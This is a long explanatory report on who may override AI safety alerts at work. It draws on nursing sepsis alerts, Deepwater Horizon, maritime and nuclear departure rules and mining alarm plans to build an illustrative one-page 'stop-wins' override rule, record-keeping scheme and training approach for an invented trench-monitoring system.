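In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, describes a dispute over an AI alert. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys couldn't cope with the fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

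Hart objected to the treatment, not the diagnosis, and the woman may well have had sepsis. The alert triggered a protocol, which the charge nurse turned into an order, so by the time it reached Hart it had far more force than a prediction. The physician's rank settled the disagreement, but only because the physician was close enough to hear it. Hart believes the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case. It said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, but the charge nurse could have agreed with that and still given the same order.

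*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal article, includes the second account, from Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and had not allowed for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew his blood for testing, although this exposed him to a risk of infection and extra cost. The test was negative.

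UC Davis disputes Beebe's description of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocols are recommended, not required, that nurses who disagree should use their judgement and contact the physician, and that it disciplines nobody for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". Under either account, the written protocol left Beebe with no right she could use at the bedside. If the hospital is right, she had a right to override but didn't know it, while by her account an override required reaching a physician and accepting a personal risk.

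The negative test doesn't prove that drawing blood was a mistake, since hospitals test to find out whether an alert is right. The incentives are more troubling, because overriding the alert could have damaged Beebe's record, while the patient bore the consequences of following a false one.

The same incentive arises in the invented trench example, where a supervisor who judges the trench safe and dismisses an alarm is wrong about 1.9% of the time. If the employer punishes only wrong dismissals, a self-interested supervisor who thinks the trench is safe will still evacuate it whenever the punishment is more than about 52 times as bad as the trouble of a false stop. The employer's disciplinary habits therefore determine how the supervisor weighs the two errors, regardless of the written safety policy.

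In disagreement A, where only the system wants to stop, that pressure may help, because leaving a trench seldom hurts anyone. In disagreement B, it does harm if a supervisor who stops work when the screen shows no alert has to explain the delay. It can also do harm when following an alert is itself risky, as Hart believed it was.

A survey suggests that other nurses are in Beebe's position. National Nurses United, a union, asked 1,042 registered nurses about AI, and 24% said it had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they couldn't, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The group is small and the results rely on the nurses' own view of what was best for the patient, but they help explain why the Right to Override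 Act focuses on health professionals.

### Deepwater Horizon

Unclear command is most dangerous when there is no time to resolve it. On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, off Louisiana, and 11 workers died. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found confusion about who was in charge.

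The rig's owner, Transocean, had divided command between two people. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the master, or captain, took over in an emergency or when the rig moved between locations. The operations manual allowed only one person in charge at a time. It let them hand over command verbally, with a public-address announcement whenever possible.

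Nobody announced a handover that night. Soon after the explosions, the subsea supervisor reached the bridge and told the master that he was activating the emergency disconnect system, which was meant to seal the well and free the rig from it. The master told him to calm down and said they weren't disconnecting. The subsea supervisor pressed the button anyway. The panel lights showed a normal sequence, but there was no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived, and the master asked his permission to disconnect. The subsea supervisor replied that he had already done it.

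The master also asked a visiting Transocean manager whether to disconnect, according to the manager's testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010). The manager wasn't in the chain of command. In Fox News' *On doomed rig there was nobody in charge*, a crew member recalled that the master reprimanded her for sending a mayday call without his authority. Transocean denied that the chain of command had slowed the response. The installation manager conceded that a split command could cause confusion but also denied that it had been a hindrance, according to *Deepwater Horizon - No one in command*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article.

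The comparison with a worksite that has no rule is limited. Both commanders were people, and the manual did put the master in charge in an emergency. The confusion over the disconnect button may not have changed the outcome either, since somebody had already pressed it and it didn't work. The Coast Guard says only that the confusion may have affected the decision. But it also found that the master didn't know he had the authority to activate the system, so the written rule was of little use to him.

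The gas alarm case is closer to the trench case. An officer on the bridge saw several alarms and had the controls to shut down the engines, a possible ignition source. She didn't shut them down because she knew of no procedure that required it and hadn't been trained in when to do it. When the engine control room phoned to ask what was happening, she didn't mention the gas.

The Coast Guard believed an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engines. But a shutdown would also have cut the power that held the rig in position, which might have damaged the connection to the well. Either choice could have been disastrous, and the company had left the decision to whoever was on watch, who would have almost no time to think.

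The crew had also quietly limited what the automatic systems could do. The chief electronics technician said it was standard practice to silence certain gas detectors so that false alarms didn't wake people. A crew member told the chief electrician that a safety shutdown on one control panel had "been in bypass for five years", which meant it would not operate, whatever the manual said about shutdowns.

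### Who takes the blame

A Safe Work Australia fact sheet lists unclear authority among the risks of AI at work. Workers may have limited authority to override an output, or not know how, and this can harm other people, for example if software produces a flawed care plan for a patient. Workers may also be responsible, perhaps legally, for AI decisions they can't control or explain. The fact sheet gives no figures on how often any of this happens. Australian businesses must control these risks, including the lack of an override procedure, as far as they reasonably can.

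In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase to describe a person who is held responsible for an automated system's failure without having been in control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on an auxiliary tank that still read full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

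Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the headlines left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so her article can't show how often operators are blamed in this way.

This kind of blame is easy when a site has no rule. If a wall collapses, the employer can blame the supervisor for trusting the system instead of using their own judgement when it showed no warning, or for ignoring the system when it raised an alarm. The employer doesn't have to defend a rule of its own in either case.

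Little research has followed what happens to people after an AI error. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 reports and found no study that tested arrangements for accountability or redress. They also point out that having a nurse at the end of a process doesn't show that the nurse had the information, time or power to control the risk.

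### Being seen to follow the AI

Fear of blame doesn't always make people defer to AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to sort images with help from an AI system, and analysed results from 449. Each freelancer answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator's ratings helped determine who would be invited back at double the pay.

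Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only how accurate they were, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. When switching was visible, it fell from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers took less of the AI's advice but were no better at spotting its mistakes.

They did this even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would look for expected accuracy on the same task, with the same AI. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good track record didn't help. Their fears may have been reasonable, because workers who later rated one another penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The trait they most wanted to defend was confidence in their own judgement.

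A supervisor whose manager receives a weekly count of obeyed alarms might have the same worry and dismiss a few to appear knowledgeable about soil. This is a guess based on a $10 image-sorting job in which wrong answers injured nobody, and supervisors may care far more about their crew than about seeming decisive. Still, the experiment and Beebe's account together suggest that what the employer appears to be watching matters a good deal. If an employer records responses to alarms without ever explaining why, supervisors have to guess whether it will think less of them for obeying or for overriding.

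### An index of human authority

In *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, Chirgwin (2026) proposes to measure whether people working with automated systems have real authority. She starts from the premise that an operator can understand a situation perfectly and still not know whether they may act. That description fits the officer who saw the gas alarms.

The Human Authority Index gives a workplace up to 25 points in each of four areas:

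- Decision clarity covers whether people can override the system, who owns each decision and when to call for help.
- Cognitive sustainability covers workload, and whether people keep the skills to step in.
- Psychosocial safety includes whether people can object or report errors without fear of blame.
- Work design covers whether the employer has deliberately assigned decisions to people and equipped them to make them.

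Chirgwin illustrates the idea with a control room for driverless mining trucks. In the bad version, operators watch more than 20 trucks and don't know when to intervene and when to let the system correct itself. In the good version, the screen shows the reason for each automatic action and whether the operator may observe, intervene or escalate. Near-miss reports rise by 34% in the good version, but that figure is illustrative, like the rest of the scenario. Chirgwin describes the index as a conceptual model that nobody has yet validated, and calls for tests of its scores against safety outcomes.

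The total score could mislead even if the questions are good. The ability to override the system is worth 8 points out of 100, so a site where nobody can override it could still score 92. Chirgwin allows users to change the weights, but an employer would do better to treat some questions as pass or fail. Two of these would identify most unprepared sites: whether a person can override the output through a documented and tested procedure, and whether a named person knows they are responsible for the decision.

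### Questions an unprepared site leaves open

Even a site with a settled habit on a normal day may have no answer when the usual people aren't in their usual places.

At a shift handover, the incoming supervisor needs to know whether an alarm dismissed at noon is still dismissed, and whether a stop from the previous shift is still in effect. Two days before the Three Mile Island accident, workers tested some valves and mistakenly left them closed, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. A sensor muted by one supervisor could similarly stay muted, and the next supervisor would assume that no alarm meant no problem.

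When several firms share a site, it may be unclear whose supervisor has the final say. The main contractor may own the trench sensors while a subcontractor employs the pipelayers and another firm supplies the excavator. Each firm may respond to alarms in its own way, which could split the response much as conflicting instructions did at Überlingen. On Deepwater Horizon, a manager from BP, which had hired the rig, stood beside the disconnect panel and told the subsea supervisor first that the well was shut in, and then to press the button. Nobody should have to work out in an emergency whether a client's remark is information, advice or an order.

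Staff in a remote control room may receive data from ten trenches without being able to see the walls. People on site need to know whether those staff can order a crew out or only advise, and whether they can overrule a supervisor who wants to stop work. The staff may have more influence in practice than their formal role gives them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente, which operates the hospital, says that decisions remain with the care teams, but on Mitchell's account the alerts determine where nurses spend their time.

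The supervisor may also be absent or unable to act. Deepwater Horizon's installation manager was in his cabin when the rig exploded, and his injuries made it hard for him to see and hear, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). A senior member of the drilling crew said he would have been on the drill floor during important tests if he hadn't been showing executives around.

When the alarm sounds, the trench supervisor might be fetching materials, driving between sites or standing under the wall that triggered it. If nobody has named a deputy, the decision falls to the most confident person present or to the software's default. In the US, a deputy who takes over the competent person's duties must be able to recognise a failing wall and have the authority to clear the trench.

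## How to write the rule down

A company can answer most of these questions on one page, before an alarm sounds. Shipping, nuclear power, mining and child protection have written rules on who may depart from an order, an operating limit or a risk score. None of these rules concerns an AI system on a worksite, but a safety manager can borrow from each.

### The ship's master and the reactor operator

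The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. Section 5.2 requires shipping companies to state the ship's master's authority clearly in their safety systems. As Marine Link quotes the Code, the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on safety and pollution prevention, and may ask the company for help.

According to Knowledge of Sea's *Master's discretion* (2024), SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, bars owners, charterers, the operating company and anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that the ship's master judges necessary for safety of life at sea.

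This settles who prevails between the ship and head office, but not what to do when a particular alarm sounds. It also helps only if people know about it. The master of Deepwater Horizon, for example, didn't know he could activate the emergency disconnect. The International Group of P&I Clubs, a group of ship insurers, publishes a discussion guide for crews called *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*.

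Other wording in the same document can weaken the rule. One ship operator's *Job Description Master* (2025) lets the master take any decision they consider necessary for safety, but also requires them to protect the owners' interests. A master deciding whether to make an expensive detour around a storm could cite either sentence. *ISM SMS Reviews* (2026), a flag registry's notice to shipping companies, requires an "explicit, unequivocal statement" of the master's authority in a crisis. That would also be a good standard for a rule about who decides whether a trench is safe.

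US nuclear plants operate under licence conditions and technical specifications that normally bind everyone. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), a plant may depart from them in an emergency. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) contains the parallel rule in the newer Part 53, which allows a reasonable departure if:

- the plant needs it immediately to protect public health and safety;
- no permitted action that would protect people adequately or equally well is immediately apparent; and
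- a senior operator, or someone with an equivalent licence, approves it beforehand.

An operator may break a limit to protect people, but not to keep selling electricity. A trench rule can likewise allow exceptions to protect people, but not to keep the job on schedule.

The older rule is less clear about staff who outrank the senior operator, because it names only the lowest rank that may approve a departure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) proposed guidance on this 25 years after the rule appeared. Under that guidance, the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the agreement of anyone who has one. An industry template had required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, which the Commission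 accepted as a stricter option.

Passing a decision about a trench upwards could let a site manager who can't recognise a failing wall overrule a supervisor who can. An employer would do better to let senior staff stop work but not restart it.

Part 53 also has a rule like stop-wins. A reactor may vary its output to follow demand only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. Any one of the three is enough, so a machine alone can have the power to refuse. The stop-wins rule goes further by giving that power to both the machine and the supervisor.

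### Alarm levels in mines

Mining's trigger action response plans, or TARPs, are a closer match because they start from instrument readings. A TARP lists several levels of danger, what triggers each level and what people must then do. Workplace Safety North's *Reference Document for Developing Trigger Action Response Plan (TARP)* (2025) gives examples for Ontario mines where rock can burst under stress.

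Each required response has a deadline, such as "immediate", "same shift" or "before work resumes". If more than a tonne of rock falls in a travelway, for example, workers must immediately stop, barricade the area and contact the supervisor and ground control, the mine's specialists in rock stability. Ground control and operations must then agree on repairs before work resumes.

The triggers include what people see and hear as well as what instruments measure, so a worker who notices rock popping doesn't have to wait for a seismic reading. After some seismic events, even the supervisor needs a re-entry permit from ground control before inspecting a barricaded area. A trench rule should also specify where the supervisor may stand during an inspection, since checking a suspect wall can be as dangerous as working beside it.

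In *Trigger action response plan development and optimisation at the Bingham Canyon Mine*, Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams describe the plans used at the large open-pit mine in Utah where all three worked. Radar measures how fast the slopes are moving. Mining pauses at level 2, and people and equipment leave at level 3. Returning to a lower level typically requires at least 24 hours of steady movement.

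Losing real-time radar coverage triggers level 4, the same level as an expected slope failure, because a missing reading can be a sign of extreme danger. In October 2019, about 330,000 tonnes of material came down in less than a minute. For the two hours before that slide, the slope had been moving too fast for the radar to measure.

The mine also revised its evacuation plan after that slide. The original trigger for clearing the lower pit was a radar trend that predicted failure within 24 hours, which seemed like enough time because the evacuation took less than three hours. Everyone got out in time, but the slope failed sooner than predicted, so the mine raised the trigger to 36 hours.

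### A default that supervisors may change

Allegheny County's child-protection tool sets a default decision, which intake supervisors may override. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the tool selects "investigate" for high-risk reports and "don't investigate" if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors override these defaults "regularly".

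Defaults for both high-risk and low-risk results may suit an office that can't investigate every family and whose investigations are themselves a burden. At a trench, a low-risk default would make a screen with no warnings an instruction to keep working, so an employer should copy only the high-risk default.

People also need to know enough about a system to use their right to override it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research by Kawakami and colleagues in which Allegheny's call screeners received little information about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable and made a game of working out together how it behaved.

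The order of steps also matters. In Grimon and Mills's trial in another county, teams heard the full allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. A trench rule could similarly require the supervisor to judge the trench at the start of each shift before seeing the AI's assessment.

### Who does what before and after the decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into four repeating steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. A rule that names only the person who decides leaves the other three steps unassigned.

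At the trench, monitoring means watching both the walls and the tablet, and assessing risk means inspecting the flagged wall. Deciding means choosing whether the crew leaves and whether it may return, and intervening means getting everyone out or letting them back in. Under the framework, decisions can follow a predefined rule or a person's judgement. A predefined rule suits the decision to leave, because time may be short. Once the crew is safe, a person's judgement is better suited to deciding whether to reopen the trench.

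People need more than formal authority to intervene. Gaube and colleagues also list skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with others. The intervention itself has to be feasible, which depends partly on its effort and cost, including the cost of an idle crew.

The framework comes with a template, which the researchers filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. In the air traffic example, both controllers and their supervisors may override the AI at once, and the template lists unclear responsibilities between them as a risk. A site with a supervisor at the trench and staff in a remote control room has the same weakness unless its rule defines what each of them may do.

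### What the document has to settle

A company needs a separate rule for each AI system. The New Zealand AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends this even for technically similar systems, because their autonomy and potential impact may differ. Each rule should cover a decision that people on site can recognise, such as whether anyone may be in a trench.

The rule then has to say who prevails when only the AI sees a danger and who prevails when only the supervisor does, because always deferring to one of them means missing a danger that only the other saw. It also needs a default for what happens until the disagreement is settled. If the crew waits outside the trench, a long argument delays work but endangers nobody, whereas if the crew stays in, whoever wants to continue work benefits from prolonging the argument.

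When the crew is out of the trench, time limits mainly protect production. Without them, an alarm that nobody investigates could close the trench all day, and supervisors would have a reason to avoid the procedure.

The rule should also require stronger grounds for an override that restarts work than for one that stops it. On the model of the US crane rule, a concern should be enough to stop work, but the trench should reopen only after a qualified person has inspected it and the inspection has been recorded.

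Protection from discipline can follow the same distinction. It should cover every honest stop, and every reopening that follows a proper inspection, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. If the company protected only correct decisions, supervisors would fear being wrong, like the oncology nurse who drew blood because of an alert she didn't believe.

The rule also has to cover deputies, contractors, system failures and software updates, which are easy to leave out because they matter only on unusual days.

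### A one-page rule for the trench

The rule below applies the stop-wins principle to the running example. Its times and procedures are invented, and a soil engineer would have to set them for a real site.

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Decision covered | Whether anyone may be in the trench |
| The system raises an alarm | Everyone leaves. Nobody may cancel the alarm from inside the trench |
| Anyone on site calls a stop | Everyone leaves, whatever the tablet shows |
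| The screen is clear | This is never a reason to enter, stay or return |
| People disagree | The trench stays empty |
| Way out | Use the marked ladder. If that is more dangerous than waiting, use the second ladder or wait at the agreed safe point. Doubting the alarm is not a reason to stay |
| Equipment | The excavator driver stops digging and lowers the bucket away from people. The pump keeps running |
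| Time limits | The crew is out within 2 minutes, and the supervisor starts inspecting within 10. After 30 minutes, the crew starts other work and the supervisor calls the soil engineer |
| Inspection | The supervisor inspects from the marked positions outside the trench and measures the flagged wall by hand |
| Reopening after an alarm | The supervisor may reopen after recording a satisfactory inspection. If the hand measurement exceeds the engineer's limit, or a second alarm sounds that shift, the soil engineer must also inspect and agree |
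| Reopening after a person's stop | The supervisor inspects, tells that person the findings and must agree to reopen. Workers keep their legal right to stay out |
| Supervisor away | The named deputy takes over whenever the supervisor can't see the trench. If neither is there, nobody works in it |
| Shift change | A stop or a sensor fault stays in force until the incoming supervisor has inspected the trench |
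| Other firms and remote staff | They follow this rule. Clients, managers and control-room staff may stop work but not restart it |
| System failure | A lost signal or a failed sensor test counts as an alarm. The supervisor may reopen after an inspection, then inspects every hour until the sensor works |
| Protection | Nobody loses pay, shifts or a good review for an honest stop, or for reopening after a proper inspection |
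| Software updates | Until the updated system passes a staged test, only the soil engineer may reopen after an alarm |

The supervisor and deputy must both meet the US legal test for a competent person. Most of the crew need to remember only the rows on leaving, which require them to get out if the alarm sounds or anyone calls a stop. The other rows are mainly for the supervisor, the deputy and the people who might phone them.

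### Testing the rule on paper

In disagreement A, the tablet shows 12 millimetres of movement, but the supervisor checked the shoring an hour ago and thinks the trench is safe. The crew leaves anyway. The supervisor sees that the excavator has bent a sensor post, measures the wall by hand and finds it hasn't moved. Work can resume after perhaps ten minutes, but the bent post counts as a sensor failure, so hourly inspections begin.

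If the supervisor finds no explanation for the alarm, the rule still allows one reopening after a satisfactory inspection. A stricter rule could require an explanation every time, but with 99 false alarms in 1,000 shifts, that might mean calling the engineer for dozens of structurally sound walls, and supervisors would be tempted to invent explanations.

**Disagreement B.** The system shows no danger, but the supervisor sees water at the foot of a wall and orders everyone out. A manager phones from the office, cites the system and asks for the crew to go back. The rule gives the manager no power to restart work. Even if the supervisor had only a feeling that something had changed, the crew would leave while the supervisor looked for a reason.

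The rule also has to work when a pipelayer objects and the supervisor disagrees. Everyone leaves the trench, and the supervisor inspects it and explains the findings. The supervisor can then reopen the trench for others but can't take away the pipelayer's legal right to refuse.

**A failed sensor.** If someone cuts a sensor cable, the lost signal triggers an evacuation. A sensor that freezes and keeps reporting zero movement is harder to catch, because the tablet looks normal. The rule therefore depends on testing the sensors. Before every shift, the supervisor should move each one slightly and check that the reading changes. A sensor that freezes after the test could go unnoticed until the next one, and in the meantime the crew's main protection is someone watching the walls.

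When the supervisor drives off to fetch materials, the deputy takes over immediately. If the deputy took over only when an alarm sounded, nobody would be responsible for noticing dangers the system missed. If an alarm sounds and the supervisor calls to say the wall is fine, the crew still stays out until the deputy has inspected it, because the supervisor can't inspect it from the road.

If the deputy is also away, the trench stays empty. Two absences could stop work there for a whole shift, and a company that finds this too expensive may be tempted to name an unqualified deputy. Training a second deputy would be safer than that, and probably cheaper than losing many shifts.

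### The override record

The override record has to connect what the system showed with what people did and what happened afterwards. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a log "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effect. Here is an entry for the bent sensor post:

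| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| System output | Alarm at 10:42, 12 mm at sensor 3, with the software version and alarm threshold |
| First judgement | Supervisor thought the trench was safe |
| Immediate action | Crew out in 90 seconds |
| Inspection | Supervisor, from the north marker: post bent, wall unmoved by hand measurement |
| Decision and grounds | Supervisor reopened at 10:51 because of the damaged post |
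| Later outcome | A second inspector agreed, and the wall hadn't moved when the crew filled the trench two days later |

The software should fill in the system output and the times. Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example includes logs that nobody can alter and tools for replaying an incident, both of which would help after a collapse. The supervisor should have to add only a few words, because supervisors who have to write more will soon enter "checked, OK" every time.

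The company also needs a short record of when the supervisor and the system agreed, including shifts when the supervisor inspected the trench and the system showed no alarm. Without it, a list of 12 overrides means little, because nobody can tell whether there were 15 alarms or 1,500.

The later outcome takes the most care to record. A wall that stays up doesn't prove the alarm was false, because a dangerous wall may also stand for a while. Injuries are too rare to show whether a supervisor's decisions are sound. In the invented trench example, a supervisor who judges without inspecting would dismiss 1.8 true alarms per 1,000 shifts. If one missed danger in ten buries somebody, that is about one burial in 5,600 shifts, or 22 years at 250 shifts a year. A record that counts only injuries would make this supervisor look excellent for most of a career. Later wall movement and a second person's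 inspection provide evidence much sooner.

Someone then has to read the records. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight by people at the task, systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over time and can lead to changes in the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. At the trench, the supervisor handles the alarm, while a safety manager with authority to change the threshold could review the records from all the trenches each month. If three supervisors report the same false alarm in wet clay, their reports together may reveal a fault that none of them could identify alone.

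The monthly figures should leave out supervisors' names, and the company should explain this to them. Otherwise, supervisors may change their decisions to improve their numbers, as freelancers in Almog's study did when an evaluator could see how often they followed the AI.

### What a low override rate means

Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61% of the cases marked for automatic investigation between December 2016 and November 2018, so they departed from it in 39%.

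That figure alone doesn't show whether staff were correcting the tool or ignoring good advice. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which the tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding wrong ones. A manager who had pushed for more agreement might therefore have made decisions less fair.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the supervisors at two sites each dispute 5 out of 100 alarms, an override rate of 5%. At the first site, 95 alarms are true and the supervisor correctly identifies the 5 false ones. At the second, only 8 are true, and the supervisor accepts nearly everything the tablet shows.

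To tell the two sites apart, the company can ask a second qualified person to inspect the flagged wall in 20 of the 95 cases where the supervisor and the system agreed, without telling that person what the supervisor concluded. The inspector should find real danger in all 20 cases at the first site and in only about 2 at the second.

This method works much less well for clear screens. If the supervisor and the system err independently, a trench that both consider safe is dangerous about once in 4,200 shifts. If the supervisor relies on the screen and misses half the dangers they would otherwise have caught, it is dangerous about once in 1,450. Even at the higher rate, a company would need more than 4,300 inspections for a 95% chance of finding one missed danger.

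It can look for minor defects instead, such as a loose brace or a small pool of water. Suppose an attentive supervisor records 80% of these and a passive one 40%. If a second inspector finds 20 defects across the sampled shifts, the attentive supervisor should have recorded about 16 and the passive one about 8. A cut-off between 12 and 13 would misclassify either supervisor only 2–3% of the time. This assumes that people who overlook small defects also overlook serious ones, which seems likely.

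Each kind of disagreement should also have its own override rate. In the invented example, the screen is clear on 892 of 1,000 shifts, and the supervisor stops work on about 45 of those. Nearly all of those stops are false alarms, so even a system that caught every danger would barely change the number.

If the number halves, a better system is therefore an unlikely explanation. The supervisor may be looking less often or may be afraid to stop work. Better shoring or drier ground could also explain the drop, so the company should check those before blaming anyone. It would take roughly 1,000 shifts at one trench to show the change clearly, so there is reason to combine records from several sites.

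| Pattern in the record | Possible explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors dispute few alarms | Accurate alarms, or supervisors who accept anything | A second inspection of sampled agreements |
| Supervisors dispute many alarms | A poor system, or pressure to finish | Hand measurements and later wall movement |
| Fewer stops when the screen is clear | Less looking, fear of stopping, or safer trenches | Minor defects that supervisors failed to record |
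| Trenches reopen within a minute or two | Inspections that exist only on paper | Whether anyone could have inspected and measured in that time |
| Overrides change after an update | A change in the system, or in trust | A staged test with the old and new versions |

Setting a target for the override rate would make the rate unreliable as evidence, because supervisors can meet any target by changing what they click, without looking at the walls more carefully.

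### Whether written rules reduce harm

The evidence is too thin to say that a written precedence rule reduces injuries. St-Laurent and Oboni come closest to testing one in *Triggering Action Response Plan (TARP) and Risk Reduction*. They studied whether alarm plans for water-pressure sensors at a mine waste storage facility measurably reduced risk. They found gaps between the intended and actual risk outcomes, and problems with communication, documentation and adapting to changing conditions. They also note that organisations often adopt such plans without systematically evaluating whether they reduce risk.

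That evidence comes from one facility and does not compare similar sites with and without a plan. Gaube and colleagues tested whether their template was usable and useful in practice, not whether it prevented harm. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2026) covers the whole ISM Code, so even a clear result would not isolate the effect of the sentence about the master's authority.

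The case for writing the rule down therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on accidents in which people didn't know who could decide. In the invented example, a site where people must justify stopping work but not continuing it misses 2.8 dangers per 1,000 shifts. The one-page rule would reduce that to about 0.3 if people followed it and inspected properly, but the calculation can't show that they would.

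An employer with many sites could test this by introducing the rule at half of them first, chosen at random. It could then run surprise drills at both groups of sites, timing how long each crew takes to leave, noting who tries to restart the work and asking everyone present who is allowed to restart it. Drills would be safer than counting burials, and also faster, because even 15,000 shifts in each group would produce only about four burials without the rule and fewer than one with it.

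## Training people to know when to disregard an AI output

Under the one-page rule, the crew leaves the trench after an alarm without anyone having to judge whether the alarm is right. Two harder judgements still fall mostly on the supervisor: deciding whether the trench is safe to reopen after an alarm, and noticing dangers the sensors miss while the screen is clear. A course can meet a legal duty to train overseers and still leave them unable to do either.

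Teaching people to be more sceptical of AI isn't enough, because they may reject good advice along with bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They overrode wrong advice only 1.4 times as often as correct advice (39% versus 28%). They responded appropriately in about 64% of trials, but would have done so in 75% if they had never overridden the AI. Richer displays raised the share of appropriate responses, but only because participants followed the AI more often.

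The task did not involve trenches, but the ratio is far below the factor of about 47 that a supervisor with authority over alarms would need in the earlier trench calculation.

### Grounds that someone can check

A good reason to disregard an output is a fact about the system or the trench that someone else could confirm. The table applies five such reasons to the running example.

| Ground | How to check it at the trench | After an alarm | When the screen is clear |
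|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions the system wasn't built for | Compare the soil, depth, shoring and weather with the supplier's written limits | The alarm may mean little, so rely on the inspection | The clear screen may mean little too, so watch the walls as if there were no system |
| A faulty or blocked sensor | Look for damage or dirt, then move the sensor slightly and see whether the reading changes | The fault explains the alarm only if it would produce that reading | Everyone leaves, as for an alarm |
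| Direct evidence against the output | Measure the wall by hand and look for cracks, bulges or water | A hand measurement at the flagged point can answer the alarm. A wall that looks fine can't | One crack or a little seepage is enough to stop work |
| A known failure pattern | Find the pattern on the site's written list and confirm that its cause is present | The pattern may explain the alarm | If the list says the system misses this danger, ignore the clear screen |
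| A change since the last reading | Compare the time of the reading with the time of the change | Most changes add danger, so this seldom answers an alarm | Stop and inspect after rain, more digging or a new load near the edge |

A reason to distrust an output isn't evidence that the opposite is true. In the invented example, the trench is dangerous on 1% of shifts. An alarm raises the chance of danger to about 8%, and a clear screen lowers it to about 0.1%. If the supervisor then learns that the sensors had failed for a reason unconnected with the wall, the chance falls back to 1% after an alarm and rises back to 1% after a clear screen. But whatever broke the sensors may also have damaged the wall. An excavator bucket that bends a sensor post, for example, could also have struck the shoring.

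A reason for disregarding an alarm has to explain the particular reading. Mud on the camera, for example, doesn't explain 12 millimetres of movement at a ground sensor. When the screen shows no alarm, there is no reading to explain, and the rule lets anyone stop work because of a concern. Trainers should therefore present the table as a guide to noticing danger, never as a list of reasons a worker must have before calling a stop.

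Supervisors can't easily predict a system's failure patterns from what they would find hard themselves. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the performance of general-purpose AI as "jagged" because leading systems manage some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. A trench monitor is much narrower, but a supervisor could still assume that a system able to detect a millimetre of movement would also detect a puddle. The employer should use the supplier's documents and the override record to keep the list of known failure patterns up to date.

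Weak reasons for disregarding an AI output often come up alongside good ones, so trainees need practice in telling them apart. Schedule pressure gives someone a reason to want the trench open, but it has no bearing on whether the trench wall is stable. Habit is more deceptive because it might have a sound basis. A crew that always carries on when sensor 3 goes off might be responding to a real fault in the sensor, but nobody knows until someone finds the cause.

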